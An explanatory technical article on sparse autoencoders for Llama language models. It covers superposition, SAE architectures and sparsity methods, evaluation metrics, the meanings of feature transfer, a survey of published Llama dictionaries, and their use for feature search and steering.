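# Sparse autoencoders for Llama models, and how far their features transfer to other models and other dictionaries

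## What a sparse autoencoder does and what transfer can mean

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network as a short list of active features, taken from a dictionary of many thousands. People can often name a feature after reading the texts in which it is active. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) reports a feature in one of Meta's Llama language models that is active only in text about Brexit. Other groups have published dictionaries for Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google DeepMind's Gemma dictionaries took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. Because dictionaries can take this much compute, researchers have good reason to ask how much of a dictionary, or of a finding made with one, carries over to another model.

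### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model such as Llama splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which then passes through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 of them. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

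state after layer ℓ = state after layer ℓ−1 + attention update + MLP update

The state at any layer is the token's starting vector plus every update so far. This running sum is called the residual stream, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* as the shared channel between the model's components. An activation is the vector at one layer for one token, and in Llama-3.1-8B it consists of 4,096 numbers.

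Inside an MLP, each number in such a vector is the output of a neuron. Some neurons have a clear meaning, but many do not, so the vector can't always be interpreted one number at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to Korean text, HTTP requests, academic citations and English dialogue. You can't tell from a high value which of the four is present.

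One explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. If features outnumber neurons, each feature cannot have its own neuron (*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, 2026). In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that ordinary training can produce superposition. They trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions and varied how often the features occurred. When features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not store the other three. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

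Feature directions that are not perpendicular overlap, so when one feature is active, its neighbours also appear faintly active. This interference stays low partly because rare features seldom occur together. Large spaces also help, because although n dimensions hold only n perpendicular directions, the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues point out, and mixed neurons have other possible causes. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on/off neuron and four features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron is on for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it is on for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training will favour the mixed neuron even without superposition. The case for SAEs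 does not depend on superposition, since methods of this kind can recover readable features without it.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE approximates an activation as a weighted sum of directions, with few of the weights above zero. It does so in two steps. The activation x, with n numbers, enters the encoder:

f = σ(E x + b)

The matrix E has one row per feature, which serves as that feature's detector. The SAE takes the dot product of each row with the activation and adds the feature's entry in the bias b to get a raw score. The function σ then sets most scores to zero and leaves none negative. The result is the code f, which has one value per feature. The code is much longer than the activation (32,768 values in the smaller dictionaries of He and colleagues), but nearly all its values are zero.

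The decoder turns the code back into a vector of the original length:

x̂ = D f + c

The matrix D has one column per feature, and that column is the direction the feature writes. The decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's value, adds up the results, and adds a fixed offset c. The output x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts E, D, b and c over billions of activations to make this quantity small:

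loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S(f) penalizes codes that are not sparse, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Training uses no predefined concepts, and the loss in this basic form does not account for how the language model later uses the activation. Bricken and colleagues note that a feature's effect on the model's output can therefore serve as an independent check.

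### One activation, two codes

A toy case shows how much this procedure leaves open. Suppose activations have two numbers and the dictionary has three features, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8), all of length one. The activation (3.6, 0.8) equals 3A + 1C. It also equals 3.6A + 0.8B. (The remaining pair would need 6C − 4B, and negative values are not allowed.)

Simple encoders can produce either code. The first encoder has detectors (1, −0.75), (0, 1) and (0, 1.25) for A, B and C, with a bias of −1 on B. Its raw scores are 3, −0.2 and 1, and setting negative scores to zero gives the code 3A + 1C. The second encoder uses the three directions themselves as detectors, with a bias of −3 on C. Its raw scores are 3.6, 0.8 and −0.2, which give the code 3.6A + 0.8B. The two SAEs have the same decoder and both rebuild the activation perfectly with two features, but C is active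 only in the first.

The two codes have the same reconstruction error and the same number of active features, but the values sum to 4 in the code with C and 4.4 in the code with B. A penalty on that sum therefore favours C. It would favour C even if the language model had in fact added 3.6 of A and 0.8 of B, so the preference is not evidence of what the model did. More generally, Barez and colleagues write that classical theory guarantees recovery of the true dictionary when its directions are close to perpendicular, but that strong overlap between directions is probably unavoidable in large language models.

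### Three ways to keep the code sparse

The earliest of these SAEs penalised the sum of the values (the L1 penalty), and their σ was ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Penalising the number of active features would be more direct, but that number does not change when a value changes slightly, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Halving every value and doubling the length of every direction would halve the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, so developers fix the length of each direction at one. This does not prevent shrinkage, in which the L1 penalty makes the value of every active feature too small. If a single feature should have the value 3, the loss is (3 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 3 − λ/2.

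TopK removes the penalty. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) keep the k largest scores for each token and set the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active features in advance and the main loss is just reconstruction error. A small extra loss term helps bring features that have stopped activating back into use. Without the penalty, there is no shrinkage, and nothing in the loss favors one code over the other in the toy example. With k = 2, both codes have zero loss, and which one a TopK dictionary learns depends on the rest of the training data and the random starting point.

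A fixed k wastes features on tokens that need little description. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which keeps the n × k largest scores across a batch of n tokens, so the number of features can vary from token to token. In the paper's tests, some tokens used a single feature and others more than 80. Because a token's code should not depend on the other tokens in its batch, the trained SAE switches to a fixed threshold, the average over many batches of the smallest score kept. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK at the same average number of features per token, in both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B.

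JumpReLU gives every feature its own learned threshold. A score above the threshold passes unchanged, and a score below it becomes zero. ReLU with a negative bias also zeroes low scores, but it subtracts the cutoff from every score it lets through. With a cutoff of 1, a score of 3 stays 3 under JumpReLU but falls to 2 under the biased ReLU. Lieberum and colleagues train their JumpReLU dictionaries with a penalty on the number of active features. This count provides no gradient for training the thresholds, so they substitute an estimate near each threshold. Researchers can control the count only indirectly, through the penalty weight λ, and usually have to train several SAEs to reach a target. The evidence on whether JumpReLU or BatchTopK works better is mixed. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error at every setting, but did less harm to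 the model's predictions only at the sparsest one.

The choice between TopK and a threshold matters when a dictionary is applied to unfamiliar activations. Strict TopK activates k features on every input, even if the dictionary suits the input poorly. With a threshold, the number of active features can change, and a change is a warning that the dictionary may no longer fit well. He et al. added a threshold to their TopK dictionaries after training. On documents eight times longer than the training texts, the number of active features rose from 50 to 55 and reconstruction error grew by 12%.

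### Measures, labels and steering

L0 is the average number of features active on one token. It measures sparsity but not quality, so papers report it alongside a measure of fidelity.

Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction captures, and two formulas for it are in use. Lieberum and colleagues divide the squared error by the error of always predicting the average activation; one minus that ratio is the explained variance. He and colleagues divide by the squared length of the activation itself:

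explained variance = 1 − ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖²

The two formulas can give very different values. Suppose the only activations are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and a useless SAE returns (10, 0) every time. The squared error is 1 for each activation. Explained variance is zero when measured against the average, but 1 − 1/101, or 99%, by the formula of He and colleagues. Figures from different suites are comparable only when they use the same formula.

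A different test puts the reconstruction in place of the real activation and lets the language model carry on. The increase in its next-token loss is the delta loss. Many papers convert it into loss recovered, with the loss after setting the activation to zero as the floor:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with SAE) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

If the original loss is 2, the loss with zeros is 12 and the loss with the SAE is 2.5, then loss recovered is 95%, even though an extra 0.5 is a large increase for a language model. Replacing the residual stream with zeros does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues' dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss by this measure, yet the model running on its reconstructions predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

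Researchers rely on automatic labels to describe what a feature means, which none of these numbers measure. He and colleagues sent GPT-4o the 20 texts that activated each sampled feature most, and it wrote a description and graded the pattern from 1 (none) to 5 (clear, with no exceptions). A manual check found about 10% of features uninterpretable. The method's weakness is that strong examples alone cannot show where a feature stays inactive. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored highly, although it also covers every other use of the word. Two features with the same label may therefore detect quite different things, and the problem grows as dictionaries get larger and their features more specific.

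Steering tests a feature by intervention. The researcher adds a multiple of its direction to the activation, or sets its value to some chosen v. A common way to do the latter leaves everything the SAE failed to rebuild in place:

new activation = x + (v − fᵢ) dᵢ

Here fᵢ is the feature's current value and dᵢ is its direction. According to Barez and colleagues, such a test should establish that the behaviour disappears when the feature is off, that it appears when only this feature is on, and that nothing else changes. In the toy example, setting C to zero changes (3.6, 0.8) to (3, 0) under one SAE but does nothing under the other, where C is already zero. A null result from steering may therefore be due more to the dictionary than to the model.

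### Why a dictionary belongs to one layer of one model

Feature numbers are arbitrary, so "feature 4,051" identifies a feature only if the dictionary is also named. Swapping features 12 and 4,051 in both the encoder and the decoder doesn't change what the SAE computes. Two training runs could therefore learn identical features in different orders, which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) have to account for before they can compare dictionaries in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*.

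The coordinates of the residual stream are also arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues use word embeddings to explain why. If you apply any invertible linear map to the vectors and undo it in the weights that read them, the model behaves identically but has different internal numbers. Rotating the toy model by a quarter turn this way leaves its behaviour unchanged but turns the activation (3.6, 0.8) into (−0.8, 3.6). The SAE, which encoded the original activation as 3A + 1C, encodes the rotated one as 2.6B + 4.5C and returns (2.7, 6.2), far from its input.

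Real transformers depart somewhat from this picture, because individual coordinates do carry special significance in practice. Anthropic's *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* (2023) tentatively attributes this to the Adam optimizer, which scales the updates to each dimension separately. That makes some axes of a given model unusual, but it gives no reason to expect coordinate 7 of one model to match coordinate 7 of another.

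A dictionary also cannot run on a model with a different hidden size. The encoder of a Llama-3.1-8B dictionary, for example, takes exactly 4,096 numbers as input. Layers of a single model share a hidden size, so a dictionary trained on one layer can be run on another. But every layer adds new material to the residual stream, and Lieberum and colleagues report that the scale of activations can vary by orders of magnitude between layers and sites, which is enough to put any fixed threshold in the wrong place.

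Transfer from a base model to its fine-tuned version is the favourable case, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights. The fine-tuned model therefore has the same hidden size and, at least at first, the same coordinates.

### Three questions under one word

"Transfer" can mean reusing a dictionary. A researcher runs the trained SAE unchanged on activations from another model and measures L0, explained variance and delta loss. He et al., for example, ran dictionaries from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on its chat version. If the two models are unrelated, the test also needs a stitch, a learned linear map from one model's activations to the other's, so the result depends on the map as well as the dictionary. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on both models at once, so it doesn't involve reuse.

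Transfer can also mean that a feature in one dictionary has a counterpart in another. Within one layer of one model, the usual test is the cosine similarity of the two features' directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Gerasimov and colleagues count 0.7 or more as a match, and some features have no match even between training runs that differ only in their random start. In the toy example, B and C have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so this rule would count them as the same feature, although their directions differ and B is active in one SAE exactly where C is active in the other. Between unrelated models, the cosine is meaningless until somebody aligns the coordinates, and a common alternative is to compare the texts on which the features are active.

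Finally, a finding can transfer, for example that a certain layer separates true statements from false ones, or that a certain feature controls whether a chat model refuses a request. Whether it holds in another model depends on that model's behaviour and computation. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form of universality, in which models arrive at similar algorithms but encode them differently, from a strong form, in which the representations converge. They consider the weak form better supported; evidence for the strong form comes mostly from similarity measures that later studies found fragile. A finding about an algorithm may need only the weak form to transfer, but feature matches across models depend on something closer to the strong form.

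The answers can differ for the same pair of models. Refusal might depend on a single direction in each model even if their dictionaries have no feature in common. The finding would then hold in both models without a dictionary being reused or features matching. A feature can also have a close counterpart in the second model that is active on the same texts, but steering that counterpart changes nothing because the later layers don't use it.

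## The published dictionaries for Llama models

A dictionary fits one layer of one model, so a researcher's options depend on which layers others have already covered. Coverage of Llama models is uneven. A team at Fudan University trained dictionaries for every layer of one base model, while Goodfire, an interpretability company, covered a single layer in each of two chat models, one with 70 billion parameters. Smaller releases fill some of the gaps for models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

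### Llama Scope

In October 2024, He and colleagues from Fudan's OpenMOSS team released a suite of 256 dictionaries for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, with two widths at each of four sites in each of the 32 layers. Dictionaries at three of the sites reconstruct the residual stream at the end of the layer, the attention block's output and the MLP's output. Those at the fourth are transcoders, which predict the MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the vector they receive. The widths are 8 and 32 times the length of the activation, or 32,768 and 131,072 features. The suite has about 21 million features in total but far fewer distinct concepts, because information can stay in the residual stream through many layers, and each layer's dictionary then needs its own feature for it.

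The training text was SlimPajama, a cleaned public collection of mostly web pages, cut into pieces of 1,024 tokens. Training therefore included no activations from positions beyond the first 1,024 tokens of a context. It also included none from conversations in Llama's chat format, which uses special tokens to mark the start and end of each speaker's turn.

Llama Scope (He et al.) uses TopK with k = 50, but ranks features by their score multiplied by the length of their direction. If every direction has length one, the score alone shows how much a feature adds to the reconstruction, but Llama Scope lets the lengths vary. Suppose feature P has a score of 2 and a direction of length 1, while feature Q has a score of 1 and a direction of length 3. With k = 1, ranking by score alone would keep P, which adds a vector of length 2 to the reconstruction, while Llama Scope keeps Q, which adds one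 of length 3.

The team also lowered k gradually during training. Under TopK, a feature outside the k largest gets no gradient from the reconstruction error and can't improve, so starting with a larger k gives more features a chance to improve. After training, the threshold that replaced the ranking turned each dictionary into a JumpReLU SAE. All features in a dictionary share one threshold, whereas each feature in Gemma's dictionaries has its own. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) reports a threshold of about 0.33 in the wide dictionary and 0.36 in the narrow one at layer 15 of the residual stream.

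These thresholds apply only after the stored weights are converted. He and colleagues' loading code does this conversion, which the same paper describes. The code first absorbs a constant by which the team rescaled activations during training. Then it sets every direction to length 1 and multiplies the feature's detector and bias by the old length, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Feature Q from the example ends up with a score of 3 and a direction of length 1. Skipping the conversion gives the wrong set of active features. With a threshold of 0.33, a feature with a raw score of 0.2 and a direction of length 2 would stay off, although its converted score of 0.4 should turn it on.

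In the team's comparison, plain SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty activated about 150 features per token, while the modified TopK dictionaries activated about 50, leaving a third as many features to read when explaining a token. But k sets this number (L0) in advance, so a lower L0 is an advantage only if the reconstruction remains as good. About 10% of the features in the team's sample were uninterpretable. If that share holds throughout, a dictionary of 131,072 features has about 13,000 uninterpretable ones.

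The team also used the two widths to study feature splitting, in which a wide dictionary has several specific features where a narrow one has a single broad feature. They concluded that splitting also leads to new features, rather than only subdividing those in the narrow dictionary. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* uses both widths at layer 15 and warns that the results do not count as replications in separate model families, since the model and layer are the same.

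The weights are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and the October 2026 paper uses the copy posted there. The features from He and colleagues are also on Neuronpedia, where anyone can look up a feature and the texts that activate it.

### Goodfire's dictionaries for two chat models

Goodfire began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an earlier chat model. In September 2024 it released a demo and described its method in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. The dictionary covered layer 19 and used ReLU with an L1 penalty. Goodfire chose this over TopK and JumpReLU because it was concerned that both seemed to produce some features that are active on a very large share of tokens, and it did not want to delay the demo to investigate.

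The L1 penalty is the same for two identical features with a value of ½ each as for one feature with a value of 1, so it doesn't discourage duplicates. Goodfire often found such "echo" features, which are active on similar inputs. These duplicates complicate any search for counterparts, because one feature in another dictionary may correspond to several in this one.

Goodfire trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of one million real conversations between people and chatbots. It had also tried web text and a model without chat training, but the resulting features worked less well in chat applications. Goodfire thinks this is because many features that influence a chat model's behaviour, such as those for the style of the coming reply, are active on the special tokens of the chat format. Web text doesn't contain those tokens. A mixture of chat and web text gave more diverse features, but more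 of them were dead (never active) or almost never active, and they seemed less suitable for steering. Goodfire suspects that each feature gets too few examples when the text is more varied but there isn't more of it.

Goodfire reports few measurements to support these comparisons, and it describes its judgement about steering as an impression. The comparisons are still relevant to anyone choosing a dictionary, because Llama Scope was trained on a base model with web text, the two options that Goodfire found less useful for chat.

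Goodfire then applied broadly the same method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The 8B dictionary covers layer 19 of 32, and the 70B dictionary covers layer 50 of 80, both about three fifths of the way through the model. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* reports an L0 of 91 for the 8B dictionary and 121 for the 70B dictionary. It gives no figure for explained variance or loss recovered, so users have to measure fidelity themselves.

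In 2024, Goodfire defined "fidelity" as the share of the loss that an SAE fails to recover, so a lower value is better. A loss recovered of 95% corresponds to a fidelity of 5%.

The 70B dictionary's features cover a wider range of topics than its training text might suggest. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* shows groups of features for cognitive biases, biomedical knowledge, physics, programming, the sounds and letters of words, and several uses of names. Other features reflect the chat format. Those for special tokens and for the model's knowledge cutoff date, which appears in every chat, often lie apart from the rest on Goodfire's map. Goodfire suggests this may be because the model or the SAE has memorised such repeated text.

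Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*, the model card for the larger dictionary, gives no width, but the size of the weights file is enough to work it out. Each feature has a detector and a direction, both with 8,192 numbers, and the file uses 4 bytes per number:

bytes per feature = 2 × 8,192 × 4 = 65,536

Goodfire's model card doesn't give the dictionary's width, but the file is 4.3 GB, enough for about 65,600 features. The width is probably 65,536, the nearest standard size and eight times the length of the activation. Neuronpedia displays a feature numbered 65,498, which is consistent with that width. The card for the 8B dictionary doesn't give a width either.

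### Removed features and claims of absence

Before release, Goodfire removed about 30% of the features in its 8B dictionary and 3.5% of those in its 70B dictionary. Goodfire says it removed both dead features and features it considered harmful, but does not report how many there were of each. The harmful ones mostly concerned graphic descriptions of crimes, which occur in parts of LMSYS-Chat-1M.

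Goodfire gave these percentages when it launched the 70B model on its online service. It writes in the cards for both downloadable models, including *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-SAE-l19*, that it also removed toxic features from these SAEs before release. The cards contain no percentages, so the public files may differ somewhat from the versions behind the service.

The removal does not seem to have shortened the list of features in the 70B file. Deleting 3.5% of the 65,536 entries would have left about 63,200 and a file of 4.1 GB, but the file is 4.3 GB. The removed features probably left empty slots. For example, Neuronpedia ran 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens each and found no activations for entry 44,478. Goodfire may have removed that feature, it may have been dead from the start, or it may be too rare to appear in 1.3 million tokens, and Neuronpedia does not show which.

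All this weakens any claim that a feature is absent. Suppose a researcher runs descriptions of violent crimes through the 8B model and finds no feature specific to them. Llama may lack such a representation at layer 19, the dictionary's training may have failed to isolate it, or Goodfire may have deleted the feature. Deletion is most likely for the topics that safety researchers study. It changes the dictionary but not Llama's computation. The deleted features' contribution becomes part of the reconstruction error, which should therefore be larger on texts that would have activated them.

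Comparisons between the two models have the same weakness. A crime-related feature that appears in the 70B dictionary but not in the 8B one is poor evidence that only the larger model represents the concept, because Goodfire removed a much larger share of the 8B dictionary. This doesn't affect claims that a feature is present, but to claim that one is absent, a researcher needs either the unfiltered weights, which Goodfire offers to safety researchers on request, or a second dictionary for the same layer.

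### What remains of Goodfire's release

Sources give different release dates for the weights. Goodfire dates its announcement 10 January 2025, and its Hugging Face page shows that both repositories were last updated on 11 January 2025. Neuronpedia's *Llama3.3-70B-IT* lists the 70B release under February 2025. The January dates are better to cite because they come from the publisher and the file host. They also imply that the files available in September 2026 were still the originals.

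Goodfire also provided both models through Ember, a now-closed service for finding features and changing their values without downloading anything. In February 2026 the company added a notice to its earlier posts that it had deprecated the demo and the API. The model cards still refer readers to Ember for the feature labels.

For the 70B model, Neuronpedia provides a substitute. According to its *Fall Update*, from late 2025, the site labels Goodfire's features, runs the dictionary on text that users supply, and has supported steering since 22 November. The labels are Neuronpedia's own, so they may differ from those in studies that used Ember. The feature's number is therefore the safer reference.

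### Other dictionaries

Andy Arditi published dictionaries for seven layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (3, 7, 11, 15, 19, 23 and 27). He and a co-author, Chen, used them to reproduce earlier work on "misaligned persona" features, which are active when a model takes on the manner of a malicious character. Neuronpedia lists 131,072 features for the layer 19 dictionary. Goodfire's dictionary is for the same layer of the same model, so Arditi's can be used to check whether a feature that seems to be missing from Goodfire's appears in another dictionary.

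*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) follows and describes in detail the training configuration that Arditi released. It uses BatchTopK with an average of 64 active features and trains on 500 million tokens. Of these, 64% come from the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books and code, and 35% come from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The remaining 1% comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples misbehaves much more widely. Neuronpedia's entry for layer 19 lists only the Pile and gives the architecture as "standard", so a researcher who relied on it would miss the chat data.

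Researchers also train their own dictionaries when the public ones lack the layer they need. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) analyses layers 7, 8 and 11 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Arditi's release includes layers 7 and 11 but not layer 8, so the researchers trained a layer 8 dictionary of the same width on 500 million tokens.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used far more text but covered fewer layers. It trained its two sets for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 8.5 billion tokens of RedPajama v2, a public collection of web pages. *sae-llama-3.1-8b-32x* covers only the MLPs of layers 23 and 29, with 131,072 features and k = 128. *sae-llama-3.1-8b-64x* adds the residual stream at both layers and doubles the width to 262,144. EleutherAI trained this set with MultiTopK, a loss from Gao and colleagues that adds up the reconstruction errors for more than one value of k. MultiTopK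 lets a user choose a shorter or longer code for the same activation by changing k after training, which tends to make ordinary TopK dictionaries perform badly.

For the older Llama 3 8B, EleutherAI published one set of dictionaries in July 2024 and a second, *sae-llama-3-8b-32x-v2*, later. In the second set, only the dictionary for layer 24 finished training. EleutherAI describes the others as early checkpoints and says the last upload came from step 7,000 of the run. A weak result with one of these checkpoints may be due to the short training.

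Layer numbers can also mislead. The change log of EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3-8b-32x* (2024) records a correction to layer names that were off by one. Groups also differ in whether they label the residual stream by the layer it enters or the layer it leaves. The Hugging Face user seonglae, in *SAEs for use with the SAELens library*, offers three small dictionaries for the residual stream before layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B. The stream doesn't change between the end of layer 23 and the start of layer 24, so these dictionaries take the same vector as input as the EleutherAI and Llama Scope dictionaries for the end of layer 23. One was trained on web text, and the other two appear to have been trained on text that Llama itself generated.

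A few more releases cover other chat models. Neuronpedia hosts a gated SAE by Julius Han for layer 25 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A gated SAE computes whether a feature is active separately from how large its value is. *Llama 3.2 1B SAEs (layers 0–15)* covers all 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer. There are also transcoders for Llama-3.2-1B and SAEs for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by training Llama-3.1-8B on the outputs of its reasoning model.

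Meta released Llama 3, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 between April and December 2024, so even the newest model in the table below is almost two years old. Goodfire's later dictionaries for language models cover DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and it listed none for Llama 4 on Hugging Face in September 2026. Other groups may have trained dictionaries for Llama 4, but findings from the dictionaries described here are about the Llama 3 generation.

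In the table, layer numbers start at zero, and the dictionaries read the residual stream unless the table names another site. For TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries without a measured L0, the L0 column gives k.

| Dictionary | Model | Base or chat | Layers | Width | L0 | Training text | Availability in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 0–31, four sites each | 32,768 and 131,072 | About 50 | SlimPajama | Weights; Neuronpedia |
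| Goodfire | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Chat | 19 | Not stated | 91 | LMSYS-Chat-1M | Filtered weights; API closed |
| Goodfire | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Chat | 50 | 65,536 (from file size) | 121 | LMSYS-Chat-1M | Filtered weights; Neuronpedia; API closed |
| Arditi | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Chat | 3, 7, 11, 15, 19, 23, 27 | 131,072 | 64 | The Pile, LMSYS-Chat-1M, 1% misalignment data | Weights; Neuronpedia |
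| EleutherAI, 32x | Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 23 and 29 (MLP) | 131,072 | 128 | RedPajama v2 | Weights |
| EleutherAI, 64x | Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 23 and 29 (residual stream and MLP) | 262,144 | Adjustable | RedPajama v2 | Weights; Neuronpedia |
| EleutherAI, v2 | Llama 3 8B | Base | 24 (others unfinished) | 131,072 | Not stated | RedPajama v2 | Weights |
| seonglae | Llama-3.1-8B | Base | Before 24 | 16,384 | 80 | FineWeb or generated text | Weights |
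| Han | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Chat | 25 | 65,536 | Not stated | Based on OpenWebText | Weights; Neuronpedia |
| *Llama 3.2 1B SAEs (layers 0–15)* | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Chat | 0–15 | 32,768 | 32 | Not stated | Weights |

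## What a dictionary of a large chat model can be used for

Goodfire's dictionary for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct covers the largest model in the table. Researchers can use it to look up features, steer the model's replies, classify texts, and search a fine-tuned version for deliberately hidden behaviour. The main auditing study uses this model and dictionary. The controlled comparisons for steering and classification mostly use Gemma 2 models with 2 or 9 billion parameters, so they are only indirect evidence about a 70B Llama model.

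### Finding a feature

A researcher can look for a topic's feature by searching labels or running a text on Neuronpedia. A more systematic way is to collect two sets of texts, one with the concept and one without, and rank all features by how differently they respond. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, use the difference between a feature's average values on the two sets:

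score = | average on texts with the concept − average on texts without it |

Ranking features by the difference between their average values on two sets of texts can favor features with large values. A feature that averages 0.9 on texts in pirate speech and 0.1 on ordinary English scores 0.8. A feature that averages 5 and 4 scores 1 and ranks higher, although it is strongly active on both sets. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by ranking features by AUC, the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher value than a text without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, whatever the scale of the feature's values.

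Both rankings can favour a feature that reflects an irrelevant difference between the two sets. When Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the feature that best identified headlines from the Obama years, they found one labelled as strings of numbers, with an AUC of 0.78.

Conversely, a search by label can miss the right feature. One feature in the same study picked out Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A label can also describe more than its feature detects. A feature labelled as mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English texts, but 0.64 after the team translated them into French, and it was not active on the French phrase at all. These features belong to a Gemma 2 9B dictionary, but the labels for Llama dictionaries come from the same kind of procedure. Anyone who monitors a multilingual chat model with a single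 feature should therefore test it in each language.

A high average label score doesn't rule out such errors. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) describes SAEs trained on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the labels for these SAEs' features scored about as well as those for the trained models. A random network's activations still depend on which tokens are in the text, which is probably enough to produce features with a clear pattern. A good label therefore shows that a feature follows something in the text, but showing that the model uses the feature requires an intervention.

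The average also counts rare and common features equally. In research notes published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues recommend weighting each feature by how often it is active. Suppose all but 100 of a dictionary's 65,536 features are interpretable, and those 100 are active on every token. More than 99.8% of the dictionary is interpretable, but if 121 features are active on a typical token, 83% of them are uninterpretable.

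### Steering

Goodfire steered Llama 3.3 70B with a feature for pirate speech. The team asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy, raised the feature's value step by step, and had Claude rate each reply from 0 to 100 for being both coherent and in pirate style.

At a strength of 0.4, the reply contained a few pirate expressions. At about 0.5, the style changed completely and the rating rose sharply. At 0.6, most facts were still correct, apart from the size of the galaxy. At 1, many facts were wrong, and the model gave astronomical quantities in nautical units such as knots, with much smaller numbers. At 1.4, every factual claim was wrong, but Claude still gave the reply a high score.

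Claude's instructions as judge covered style and coherence, and the reply at a steering strength of 1.4 had both. Goodfire suggests asking the judge to check facts too, or scoring them separately, but warns that the ratings may still miss other problems. It does not know how steering damages the model's recall of facts. The demonstration covers one feature and one question, so the same strengths can't be assumed to apply to other features. It shows that steering can work well in only a narrow range of strengths, and that a language model's ratings may not reveal where that range ends.

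Goodfire also reports that dictionaries narrower and sparser than usual are better for steering, especially around the middle of the model, while classification probably benefits from wide dictionaries at early or late layers. Feature splitting may explain this. If a wide dictionary divides pirate speech into a feature for greetings, one for nautical terms and one for grammar, raising one feature changes only part of the style. A classifier can combine all three and may gain from the finer distinctions.

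Goodfire reports this from experience, without measurements. Later tests on Gemma support only part of it. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a dictionary's width made little difference to classification, but dictionaries with more active features per token did better. Their conventional classifiers worked best at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, near the middle of the model.

*AxBench* is the main test of whether SAE steering is competitive with other methods. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts at each of two layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using labels from Neuronpedia. They gave each steered model ordinary instructions, and a language model rated the replies 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

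overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A reply rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any of the three ratings makes the overall score zero. For each concept, the team chose the steering strength that worked best on half of the instructions and measured the result on the other half. They also tested how well each method detects the concept in text. The table gives averages over the four layers for the methods most relevant here.

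| Method | What it does | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks for the concept in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes small matrices added to the model | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
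| SAE, feature chosen by label | Uses the feature whose label names the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
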